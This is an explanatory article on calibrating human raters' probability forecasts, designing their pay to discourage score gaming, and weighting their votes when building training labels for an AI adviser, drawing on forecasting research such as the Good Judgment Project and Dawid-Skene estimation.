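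Reports of 0 and 1 need separate treatment because their logits are infinite. They can also be less reliable than slightly weaker claims. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that 7.8% of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts claimed complete certainty, and only 84% of those came true. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. The curve can't reproduce this drop when *b* is positive, because a higher report then always gets a higher corrected probability. The developer can give claims of certainty their own row and directly use the share that came true.

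Similar corrections exist for forecasts of quantities, such as days until delivery. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes a correction that uses a single number to adjust a forecaster's whole range of probabilities, and illustrates it with the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters.

None of these corrections can make a rater better at telling good suppliers from bad ones. All 25 orders that Nadia put at 0.9 become 0.79, including the five that did not arrive on time. The groups and their shares stay the same, so the discrimination term does too. Correction can lower Nadia's Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.20 at best. Using different corrections for new and established suppliers could improve discrimination across her whole record, but only because the developer would add information about the suppliers.

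### How many outcomes a correction needs

Nadia's 100 outcomes give an estimate of 0.6 for *b*, with a standard error of about 0.14. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9, so the corrected value of her 0.9 could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.87. With 400 outcomes, that range would narrow to between 0.73 and 0.84.

A rough correction can still be better than none. For a rater with Nadia's habits, fitting *a* and *b* starts to improve the average Brier score after roughly 40 outcomes. Before that, errors in the fitted values do more harm than the overconfidence. If the true *b* were 0.8, the correction would help less, and the developer would need about 190 outcomes. Items that depend on the same event count for less here too.

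Few raters will have records that long in their first months, so the developer can start by fitting one correction to everyone's items. As a rater's outcomes arrive, the developer can shrink the rater's *b* towards the group's, as with scores, by giving the rater's own value a weight of *n*/(*n* + *k*). If raters' true values of *b* have a standard deviation of 0.2, and their reports are spread out like Nadia's, *k* is about 50. A rater with an estimated *b* of 0.6 after 50 outcomes, in a group with a *b* of 0.8, therefore gets 0.7.

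Pooling different kinds of items is riskier. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts on the populations of large cities. The analysts were overconfident when they gave population ranges but underconfident when they judged true-or-false statements comparing populations. A correction learned from the ranges would have made the true-or-false answers worse.

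### Score first, correct afterwards

The developer should score the 0.9 that Nadia stated, and only then convert it to 0.79 for other uses. Scoring the corrected number would reward raters for staying overconfident. A rater who believed 0.79 would do best by stating 0.9, because an honest report of 0.79 would be scored as 0.69.

It gets worse if raters react to the correction and the developer keeps refitting it. Suppose Nadia feels 90% sure, knows that *b* is 0.6 and wants her corrected report to be 0.9, so she states 0.975. Events she feels 90% sure of still happen only 79% of the time, so the next fit gives a *b* of 0.36, and she has to state 0.998. After a few more rounds, nearly all her reports are at the ends of the scale. The developer can then no longer tell her strong opinions from her mild ones, even with further corrections.

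Scoring Nadia's original report with a proper scoring rule removes her financial reason to exaggerate, because her pay no longer depends on the correction. She might still exaggerate to gain more influence over the AI adviser. If *b* keeps falling from batch to batch, she may be exaggerating.

Corrections also go out of date. If Nadia learns to say 0.79 when she used to say 0.9, the old correction lowers her good forecast to 0.69. With 90-day items, even the newest outcomes reflect how she judged three months ago. The developer should refit often, test each correction on a batch not used to fit it, and be ready to drop a rater's old correction after any training.

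### Does feedback teach calibration?

Weather forecasters are the usual example of people who have learned to be calibrated. They find out within a day or so whether it rained, and they forecast again on the next shift. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from several US programmes that weather forecasters could give reliable (the meteorologists' term for calibrated) probabilities.

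An earlier experiment suggests that good calibration may be partly specific to the questions forecasters practise. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) studied 14 forecasters at the National Weather Service office in St. Louis between November 1972 and March 1973. On 257 occasions, the forecaster on duty made forecasts for three 12-hour periods, giving 771 sets. The forecasters gave the average chance of rain at a point in the area, which is how the service officially defines its rain forecasts and what they estimated every day. These probabilities were quite reliable. They also gave the chance of rain at one or more of 20 gauges spread across the area. On this less familiar question, their average probability was considerably lower than the frequency of rain, even though they had the same knowledge of the weather in both cases.

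The St. Louis study had no comparison group that wasn't told the outcomes, so it can't show that feedback caused the good calibration. *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1985) covers a comparison between the first and second years of a field experiment at Zierikzee in the Netherlands. Later researchers cite that work as evidence that feedback on calibration helps weather forecasters. But by the second year forecasters also have more practice, so the effect of feedback is hard to isolate.

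Laboratory studies can control the feedback. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions and gave them comprehensive feedback after every session. People learned a good deal, almost all of it after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions found the same pattern. Learning this fast suggests that people mostly discovered a simple adjustment, such as "say 0.8 when you feel like saying 0.9". This is much like the developer's correction, except that the rater applies it.

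The type of feedback also matters. A developer can tell raters what happened on each item, or show them how their stated probabilities compare with the results, as a calibration table does. Kelly and Mandel review several studies in which showing raters this comparison improved calibration. Telling them the outcome of each item had mixed results, and sometimes raters swung from overconfidence to underconfidence. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) reports a side effect of feedback. People who received feedback on their performance switched from two-digit probabilities to rounder ones, and those who saw their calibration and discrimination used fewer different numbers. Rounding does little harm if the extra digits were guesses, but it discards information if the rater could tell a 0.72 from a 0.78.

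### Training in the Good Judgment Project

The largest randomised test of training comes from the first three seasons of the Good Judgment Project. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in a team, with or without an hour of online training before their first forecast. The training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models where suitable, and watch for overconfidence and excessive caution. In a quiz during the training, they also stated their confidence in each answer and then learned how accurate they had been.

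| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

A forecast counts as "correct" here if the outcome the forecaster thought most likely is the one that happened. Training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the benefit lasted all season. About 1.4 points of the change came from lower confidence and about 0.8 from better accuracy.

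Mellers and colleagues applied Murphy's decomposition to the first two seasons, when the training took about 45 minutes. Calibration improved in both, but the effect was only just statistically significant. The evidence that discrimination improved was much stronger. Training can therefore improve discrimination, which a statistical correction can't. This is probably because advice such as checking how often similar events happen changes the forecast itself.

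Every group received Brier scores as questions closed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of feedback. The forecasters were also unusually well educated and motivated, and even the untrained ones working alone were only about 4 points overconfident, compared with about 9 in earlier research. Raters who start out worse might gain more from the course, or might pay less attention to it.

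Moore and colleagues compare their political forecasters with the weather forecasters, who had an average Brier score of 0.13 for the next day's rain. The political forecasters scored 0.14 in the last week before a question closed and 0.10 on the last day. These scores don't show that the two groups were equally calibrated, because Brier scores also depend on discrimination and on the uncertainty of the events.

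### When the lesson comes three months late

A weather forecaster may get hundreds of results a year, most of them while they still remember their reasoning. Someone who judges suppliers in 90-day batches gets only about four rounds of results a year, and one port strike can make a well-calibrated rater look extremely overconfident for a whole round. Adjusting for that round could make the next forecasts worse.

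Theory gives some reason to expect a difference. *A subjectivist view of calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems about an ideal assessor whose probabilities are consistent and who updates them correctly. Such an assessor should always expect to be calibrated if they know the outcomes of all earlier events before making each new judgement. Without those outcomes, they should expect this only under further conditions. The theorems don't predict how quickly a real person learns.

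The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for an average of 114 days, about as long as in the supplier example. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in calibration between people with one, two and three years of experience. They report that calibration improved between the beginning and end of a tournament year, but they write in their discussion that the data contain no evidence of such improvement.

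This is weak evidence that delay prevents learning. Nobody in the project received the same outcomes sooner, and forecasters who were well calibrated from the start had little room to improve. The laboratory and weather studies differ from the tournament in their questions and participants as well as their timing, so comparing them with the tournament can't isolate the effect of delay. A more basic problem for forecasts that take ten years is that most forecasters will get few fully independent rounds of long-term forecasts in their lifetimes, as the research organisation Rethink Priorities notes.

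For 90-day items, raters can practise on old supplier statements like those used as test items and see a calibration table the same afternoon, so the developer doesn't have to wait to give them feedback. If most learning comes after the first round of feedback, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found, one session of about 200 old items could provide much of the benefit.

### Learning the test instead of the subject

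Practice of this kind may teach raters only how to do well on the practice questions. The blog post *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* reports that two beginners in a short course by Hubbard Decision Research were grossly overconfident on the first set of questions and perfectly calibrated on the last. The author describes calibration as a skill that applies across subjects, but both sets came from the same course, so the improvement does not show that either person would be well calibrated outside it.

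Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that their training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004), in *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, had better results when the task stayed the same and only the numbers changed. People gave ranges for future values in a series of numbers, received feedback, and then gave ranges for new series. They were overconfident at first but improved significantly, and not simply by hedging.

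Kelly and Mandel tested a longer Hubbard course, which takes three to four hours, on their 70 analysts. The analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions and gave 20 ranges before the course, then did the same with new questions afterwards. The course reduced overconfidence on the ranges but made the analysts more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Average bias fell from 21 points of overconfidence to 1 point, but this overstates the improvement because the average combines opposite errors. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other.

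The most likely explanation is that the course taught analysts to be less confident about everything. It warned them mostly about overconfidence, told them to start with very wide ranges, and had them imagine that each answer was wrong and explain why. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the change could have come from taking the test twice. Even so, a developer who tested only the ranges would have called the course a success and might then have given it to raters who were already too cautious.

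The Good Judgment Project is the best evidence against the objection. People took a short course with a quiz, then forecast wars, elections and treaties for months. The trained groups stayed better calibrated than the untrained ones on questions the course had never mentioned. But the gain was only about two percentage points, and the course taught forecasting methods as well as how to use the probability scale.

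A developer can test whether training works for its own raters by training a random half of them on old supplier statements. In the calibration tables for the next batch, it should compare the two halves separately on each kind of item, such as deliveries and certificates, and show underconfidence as clearly as overconfidence.

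## Paying raters and stopping them from gaming the score

The raters who judged supplier statements on 31 December expect their pay in January, but the delivery notes that show how accurate they were arrive three months later. The developer can therefore split the pay into one part for doing the work, one for early signs of quality and one for accuracy.

### Three payments for one batch

Suppose each of the 100 raters judges 120 statements. Of these, 100 are delivery forecasts and 20 concern quality certificates that a clerk has already looked up. Careful work takes about six hours, while a rater who types the first number that comes to mind can finish in two. The developer pays:

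- $1 per statement on 31 December, whatever the answers
- $2 in mid-January for each certificate statement the rater got right
- a bonus in April, after all the deadlines have passed.

The April bonus, in dollars, is

$$150 + 2000\,(\bar{L} - L)$$

where *L* is the rater's average Brier loss on the 100 forecasts and *L̄* is the other raters' average loss on the same forecasts. The bonus can't fall below zero. Honest forecasts still earn the most, because raters can't affect the number that the developer compares them with. Each forecast now pays $20 per point of Brier loss, so the phone call to Norvik's shipping agent, which was worth four cents at $1 per point, is worth 80 cents.

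| | Good rater | Average rater | Careless rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier loss over many items | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Certificate statements right | 95% | 85% | 60% |
| Base pay | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| Expected January bonus | $38 | $34 | $24 |
| Expected April bonus | $210 | $150 | $50 |
| Expected total | $368 | $304 | $194 |
| Range that luck produces 95% of the time | $325–$411 | $260–$348 | $150–$238 |

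Almost all of the luck is in the April bonus. If a rater's relative score on one forecast has a standard deviation of 0.11, the average over 100 forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.011, which is worth $22. A good rater will earn less than an average one about one time in 50. If the suppliers share ports in groups of five, as in the earlier example, the standard deviation of the bonus rises from $22 to about $33.

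The average rater earns $110 more than the careless one for four more hours of work, so the incentive to be careful is $27.50 for each extra hour. But the careless rater still makes $97 an hour, so the developer should use the January results to decide who gets another batch.

The April bonuses total $15,000 whatever the suppliers do, because every dollar a rater gains by beating the others comes out of the others' bonuses. The total can change only if a rater's bonus reaches the floor of zero.

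### Pass marks and proportional bonuses

The developer could instead pay $200 in April to everyone with an average loss of 0.21 or less, and nothing to anyone else. This is easier to explain, but it gives most raters little reason to improve.

| Improvement in the rater's true average loss | Extra expected pay, pass/fail | Extra expected pay, proportional |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.25 to 0.24 | $0.60 | $20 |
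| From 0.21 to 0.20 | $64 | $20 |
| From 0.18 to 0.17 | $0.60 | $20 |

A pass mark can also give raters a reason to exaggerate their forecasts. A rater who expects to fall just short can pass only by scoring higher than expected, and exaggerated forecasts make that more likely.

Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of bonus in a mathematical model of people who rate AI answers. The company can't see what share of items a rater treats with care, so it checks *n* items, for example by showing them to the rater twice, and pays according to how many pass. Under both bonuses, the company gains less than it would if it could see the rater's care directly and pay for it. This shortfall shrinks as *n* grows, but at a different rate for each bonus.

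| Bonus | Shortfall shrinks in proportion to | Checks needed to halve the shortfall at 100 checks | Checks needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 1/√(*n* log *n*) | About 320 | About 5,400 |
| Proportional | 1/*n* | 200 | 1,000 |

The last two columns use the formulas as if they were exact, but the formulas describe only the general pattern for large *n*. Liu and colleagues also prove that no other contract can close the gap faster than 1/*n*.

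The shortfall comes mainly from risk. Raters in the model dislike uncertain pay, so the company has to pay them extra to accept it. More checks steadily average out the luck in a proportional bonus, but under a pass/fail bonus, raters also respond to more checks by changing how hard they work. Extra care helps a rater most near the pass mark, where one more passed item could decide the bonus. Well above the mark, a rater will almost certainly pass anyway, so raters put in only enough effort to land a little above it. More checks make the result more predictable, so raters can work closer to the mark with little danger of failing. This cancels part of the benefit of the extra checks, and the risk of missing the bonus falls only slowly.

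The result depends on several assumptions:

- Raters dislike risk, and each further increase in care costs them at least as much effort as the last.
- They can choose any level of care, and it is the same for every item.
- The checks are independent, and the company knows enough about raters to predict how they will respond to a contract.
- The ideal level of care is neither zero nor complete.

If raters don't mind risk, a proportional bonus reaches the ideal with any number of checks. Frick and colleagues found earlier that the ranking reverses if raters can choose only between a few fixed levels of care. Pass/fail bonuses are then the best kind, and their shortfall shrinks exponentially with the number of checks. A company can easily tell a rater who is careful on 90% of items from one who is careful on 50%, but not from one who is careful on 89%. Being able to choose any level of care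 seems closer to how people work, though Liu and colleagues tested their results only in simulations.

Improving the checks helps, as does adding more. In the earlier example, careful raters repeated their own choices 90% of the time but agreed with an expert only 58% of the time. If the ideal is for raters to take care on 90% of items, a proportional bonus based on agreement with the expert needs about 50 times as many checks as one based on repeated choices to come equally close to that ideal.

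### Does paying for accuracy improve the work?

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that higher pay led online workers on Mechanical Turk to do more work but not better work. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid. But paying workers by quota, for completing a set amount, produced better work for less money than paying them by the piece.

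Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues tested bonuses for quality, rather than higher pay for everyone, in randomised experiments for *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). Bonuses improved results only on tasks where more effort led to better work, and only if they were large enough for workers to notice. Where bonuses worked, the exact pass mark made little difference, which suggests that the disadvantage of pass/fail bonuses may be smaller in practice than in theory. Workers without a bonus also seemed to believe that a requester might reject very poor work, so even ordinary pay gave them some reason to be careful.

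Neither experiment made people wait months for a bonus. Effort probably improves ratings of the certificate statements, since anyone can look up a register. It may improve delivery forecasts less, because raters can't find out some of the relevant facts. The developer can test whether the accuracy bonus improves the forecasts by giving a random half of the raters a flat $150 in April instead and comparing the two halves' Brier losses.

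### Waiting until April

An average rater gains $110 by being careful, but $100 of that arrives in April. Suppose the rater values a dollar in April at 95 cents today, sees a 70% chance that the company will pay, and has an 80% chance of still working there, which the company requires for payment. The $100 is then worth 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × $100, or about $53. This lowers the return on careful work from $27.50 to about $16 an hour, so a rater who could make $20 an hour elsewhere would make more by rushing.

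Impatience accounts for the smallest part of this loss, so paying interest on the bonus would do little. Letting raters who leave keep their bonuses and putting the $15,000 in a third-party account on 31 December would help more. If this raises the rater's trust to 95%, careful work earns about $25 an hour again.

Raters who expect to leave before April have especially little reason to work carefully if leaving costs them the bonus. Without it, even a good rater can expect only $158 for six hours of careful work, while a careless one can expect $144 for two hours. Newcomers are the most likely to collect the early pay and leave, so the developer can give them a small first batch and offer more work once the January checks are done.

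Delay can also distort forecasts if one answer would earn points sooner than the other. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a leading forecaster on the site CSET-Foretell who was answering a question about antitrust lawsuits against technology companies. The forecaster had a reason to overstate the chance of "yes", because a "yes" would bring points soon, while a "no" would probably take five years, by which time the forecaster wouldn't care about the points.

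A badly designed score can have the same effect on patient forecasters. Several platforms, including Good Judgment Open, averaged a forecaster's daily scores over the days that a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks. If it doesn't, the question stays open for a year, and everyone can safely say 0 for the other 50 weeks. A forecaster who reports *p* for the first two weeks expects a loss of

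$$0.1\,(1-p)^2 + 0.9 \times \frac{2}{52}\,p^2$$

Those two weeks are the forecaster's whole record if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. The loss is lowest when *p* is about 0.74, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% does best by reporting 74%. Dividing by the scheduled length of the question, even when it closes early, fixes this. The supplier raters answer only once, so they can't exploit this flaw, but they could if the developer let them revise their forecasts until the goods arrived.

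### Prizes for the top few

Many forecasting contests pay only the best performers. This costs less than paying everyone and attracts more attention, but it changes what contestants should report.

Suppose Kira and Jonas forecast only the Norvik delivery, and the one with the better score wins $100. Kira believes Norvik has an 80% chance of delivering and expects Jonas to report 0.9. If she reports 0.8, she wins only if Norvik fails, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting 0.95 would let her win if Norvik delivers, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating raises her expected Brier loss from 0.16 to 0.18 but quadruples her chance of winning.

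The temptation to distort answers is smaller with more questions and more contestants, but it doesn't disappear. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions about quantities, in which a perfect forecaster competed against 30 others. With honest answers, the perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, little better than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled and honest forecasters reached the top five less often than unskilled ones, whose wilder guesses sometimes all came true.

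Real contestants have noticed that they can choose forecasts to improve their chance of a prize. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, quote his explanation of the method. He modelled the games and the other entries, then searched for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize".

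Prizes also reward people for keeping what they know to themselves. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster said prize money was a reason to comment less.

The April bonus has this fault too, because it compares raters with one another. Suppose everyone gives Norvik a 0.7 chance until Ines learns that its furnace is broken and lowers her forecast to 0.3. If she is right about the odds, she expects to beat the others by 0.16, which is worth $3.20. If she tells them, they all change their forecasts and she gains nothing. The developer could compare raters with a fixed number instead, or reward them partly for the accuracy of the group's average, as Sempere and Lawsen suggest. But the total cost would depend on how well everyone did, so the developer couldn't set aside the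 exact sum in advance. Comparing raters with one another does little harm if they are meant to work separately.

### A lottery in place of a prize for the best score

Witkowski and colleagues found a way to award a single prize without rewarding exaggeration. They first prove that some randomness is unavoidable, since no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. Their mechanism is a lottery in which forecaster *i* wins with probability

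$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(S_i - \bar{S}_{-i}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of forecasters, *S*ᵢ is one minus the forecaster's Brier loss, and the last term is the other forecasters' average score. All forecasters start with the same chance of winning, which rises or falls with how far their score is above or below the others' average. In the contest with Jonas, Kira expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 0.8 and 49.4% if she reports 0.95, so reporting honestly is now her best strategy.

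The lottery is fair but not very selective, because nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*. With many events, the organiser can run a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize. However, this version guarantees honesty only if what forecasters learn about one event doesn't change their beliefs about the others, which isn't the case when the events involve suppliers who share a port.

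It also needs many events. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that with *n* forecasters, the number required grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, compared with log *n* when forecasters are honest and the best score wins. For example, if one forecaster is perfect and 99 are always certain and always wrong, the perfect one has a 2% chance of winning each lottery, and each of the others has just under 1%. After 100 events, the perfect forecaster will have won two lotteries on average, but the luckiest of the others will usually have won four or more.

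Frongillo and colleagues offer a compromise from machine learning. The organiser still draws the winner at random, but the odds rise smoothly with each forecaster's total score, so a small change in a report changes the odds only slightly. Forecasters may gain by shading their reports, but never by moving them more than a small, known distance from their beliefs. The number of events needed then grows only with log *n*, as it would if everyone were honest.

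A developer doesn't need any of this if it can afford to pay all its raters in proportion to their scores. But Sempere and Lawsen point out that titles and public rankings can reward exaggeration in the same way as prize money. If the developer announces a "rater of the month" or promotes the top 2%, some of the temptation to exaggerate returns.

### Scoring well without judging well

Raters who want a better score than their judgement deserves have several other options.

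| Shortcut | Sign in the records | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Picking easy items | The rater often skips close calls | Assign items at random and pay the bonus only for complete batches |
| Colluding | Two accounts make the same unusual mistakes, often minutes apart | Verify identities and don't reveal who else has the same items |
| Influencing the outcome | Lonely, confident forecasts come true for suppliers the rater has links to | Exclude raters with links and keep the money on each item small |
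| Copying a price or an AI forecast | Answers stay very close to the source and change when it changes | Save the source's forecast and pay for improvements on it |

Raters can improve their average score by choosing which items to forecast, even if they know the exact odds. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a rater with an average Brier loss of 0.16 should skip every event with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, because even stating its exact probability would be expected to raise that average. They suggest that organisers could fill in skipped questions with the group's typical forecast. In the supplier scheme, that would reward skipping, because individual errors partly cancel, giving the group's average forecast a lower loss than the average rater. If the raters' forecasts on each item have a standard deviation of 0.15, the loss is 0.0225 lower, so a rater who skipped everything would earn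 $195 in April instead of $150. Raters could get the same advantage by copying the group's average, so they shouldn't see it before they answer.

Raters gain less from colluding when outcomes decide the score than when agreement does, but they can still lower the standard they must beat. For example, a rater could open a second account and submit terrible forecasts from it. If that account has a loss of 0.6 and everyone else averages 0.2, the rater's bonus rises by about $8. With only three raters on each item, it would rise by about $4 for every forecast the two accounts shared. The second account would also collect $120 in base pay, which may be the first motive for this kind of fraud.

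A rater gains more from influencing an outcome when they disagree with the group. If the others give Norvik a 0.8 chance of delivering and one rater gives it 0, that rater earns $32 more if Norvik fails than if it delivers. Few people would sabotage a delivery for $32, but a friend at the warehouse might sign the delivery note after midnight so that it counts as late. Paying more for accuracy on each item increases this temptation, so it is safer to spread the money over more items.

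Raters who can respond to one another's forecasts can also mislead one another. In July 2017, an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica released a poll that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Michigan senator Debbie Stabenow. The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents on the betting site PredictIt. The firm denied trying to move the market, but anyone who expected the fall could have profited from it.

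### Copying a price or an AI forecast

Copying is probably the hardest shortcut to prevent, because a copied forecast is often better than the rater's own. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how hard it can be to improve on a good source. Half its questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters, nearly all AI systems, can see each market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due.

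Using results up to 11 August 2026, Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 forecasters scored significantly worse than the price on the day their forecasts were due. None clearly beat that price after correction for the number of tests. The forecasters had seen an older, less accurate price (with a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.077), so some of the 442 may have matched the price they saw. Compared directly with that older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard still scored no better than if they had copied it.

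The benchmark's test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where answering 0.5 to everything scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9, so the models' departures from the price made their forecasts worse on average.

There is no public market on Norvik's delivery, but a rater can ask an AI system about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) also reports that a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same limitation and planned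 a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

In a more recent contest with new human forecasts, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 lead is far too small to rule out luck, though four of the ten professionals outscored every individual AI system. The best systems are specialised, but Alexander estimates that general ones such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. An ordinary rater who copies one of them may well score better than one who works alone.

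This would give the developer accurate forecasts but misleading records. The rater's score would measure the AI's skill, so the developer couldn't use it to decide whose judgement to trust on other matters. The developer would also be paying $150 or more for forecasts it could produce itself for very little.

The developer can run the same AI systems on 31 December, save their forecasts and pay raters only for improving on them. Suppose the AI gives Norvik a 0.7 chance and a rater has good reason to say 0.8. At $20 per point, the rater gains $1 if Norvik delivers and loses $3 if it fails, for an expected gain of 20 cents. A rater who copies the AI's forecast gets nothing. The rate would have to be much higher to make it worthwhile for raters to do research, and the developer might find that few of them can improve on the AI.

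Including certificate statements that the AI systems get wrong, perhaps because the register changed that morning, can help show whether a rater is copying them. A rater who copies will repeat the AI's mistake instead of finding the right answer in the register. This is a better test than close agreement alone, since two careful forecasters with the same evidence should often agree.

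## Using rater scores in training data

Petra marks the statement "Norvik will deliver by 31 March" as true, while three other raters, Omar, Lucia and Sven, mark it as false. A majority vote would label the statement false, and the AI adviser would learn from that label. But the raters' records show that Petra is right about 90% of statements and the other three are each right about 60%, so the majority may well be wrong.

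### One good rater against three weaker ones

Suppose the statement was as likely to be true as false before anyone judged it, and each rater is equally accurate on true and false statements. A rater with accuracy *a* calls a true statement true with probability *a*, and a false one true with probability 1 − *a*. An answer of "true" therefore multiplies the odds that the statement is true by *a*/(1 − *a*), and an answer of "false" divides them by the same amount. If the raters make their mistakes independently, the developer can multiply these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

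$$\ln\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} = \sum_j v_j \ln\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}$$

Here *v*ⱼ is 1 if rater *j* says "true" and −1 if the rater says "false". Each vote has a weight of ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), the log-odds that the rater is right.

Petra's weight is ln 9, or 2.20. The three weaker raters each have a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41, for a total of 1.22. The difference of 0.98 corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1 that Petra's answer is right, or a probability of about 0.73. If the developer had used the accuracies themselves as weights, the three weaker raters would have outvoted Petra by 1.8 to 0.9.

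A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who has been right on ten out of ten statements would get an infinite weight, so the developer should move the accuracy estimates of raters with short records towards the group's average before calculating the weights. If 70% of suppliers deliver on time, the developer also adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the sum. The probability that Norvik will deliver then rises to 0.86.

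Many raters are better at recognising true statements than false ones, or the reverse. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) therefore give each rater separate accuracies for true and false statements. Suppose a rater approves 95% of true statements and 40% of false ones. An approval multiplies the odds that a statement is true by only 2.4 (0.95 ÷ 0.4), but a rejection divides them by 12 (0.6 ÷ 0.05).

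The developer can train on the 0.73 directly instead of rounding it up to "true". If the training software accepts only definite labels, Raykar and colleagues suggest copying the example. For instance, a label of 0.8 becomes eight copies marked true and two marked false. The same approach works for comparisons whose outcome will show which answer was better. Training a reward model on a label of 0.73 moves the favoured answer's lead in score towards 0.98, while training on a label of 1 keeps increasing the lead.

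### When raters make the same mistakes

The calculation overstates the case against Petra if Omar, Lucia and Sven all rely on the same trade newsletter. If they always give the same answer, their three votes provide only one rater's evidence. The odds that Petra is right are then 9 ÷ 1.5, or 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. If they copy the newsletter on a random half of the statements and judge the rest independently, the probability is still 0.84.

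Larger groups can reverse the label. If six independent raters with 60% accuracy disagreed with Petra, the probability that her answer is correct would fall to 0.44. If all six had copied the newsletter, that probability would still be 0.86, and a developer who treated them as independent would be training on a label that is probably wrong.

A developer can use resolved statements to detect the copying. Two independent raters who are each wrong 40% of the time should both be wrong on about 16% of statements. If Omar and Lucia are both wrong on nearly 40%, the developer should count them as one rater. Errors also overlap for reasons other than copying. Raykar and colleagues, who worked on medical images, note that almost all radiologists give the same label to an advanced cancer because it is easy to see.

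### Estimating accuracy and truth together

On 31 December, the developer may have thousands of answers from new raters and no outcomes for them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced a similar problem with patient records, where the true answer to a question was often unavailable. Their method estimates the raters' accuracy and the true answers together:

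1. For each statement, take the share of raters who called it true as a first estimate of the probability that it is true.
2. Score every rater against these probabilities as if they were outcomes.
3. Recalculate each statement's probability, using the raters' new accuracies to weight their votes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method gives more weight to raters who often agree with other reliable raters, and less to those who answer at random. But it assumes that raters make errors independently, and it can fail badly when they don't. Suppose Petra's three colleagues always copy the newsletter. The four raters then all agree on 58% of statements. Even if the developer starts from the correct accuracies, 90% for Petra and 60% for the copiers, the second round of calculations already favours the copiers wherever they disagree with Petra. After a few more rounds,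 the method estimates the copiers' accuracy at nearly 100% and Petra's at about 58%.

When a statement resolves, the developer can use the outcome to constrain the estimates by fixing that statement's probability at 1 or 0. If the raters' errors are independent, a handful of outcomes is usually enough to rule out the solution that swaps true and false. Copied errors are harder to fix, because 30 resolved statements have little influence among 1,000 unresolved ones. But the copiers will be right on only about 18 of those 30 and Petra on about 27, so the outcomes alone can show that she is more accurate. The developer should therefore calculate accuracy only from outcomes for raters who have them, and use the method to estimate accuracy only for raters who have none.

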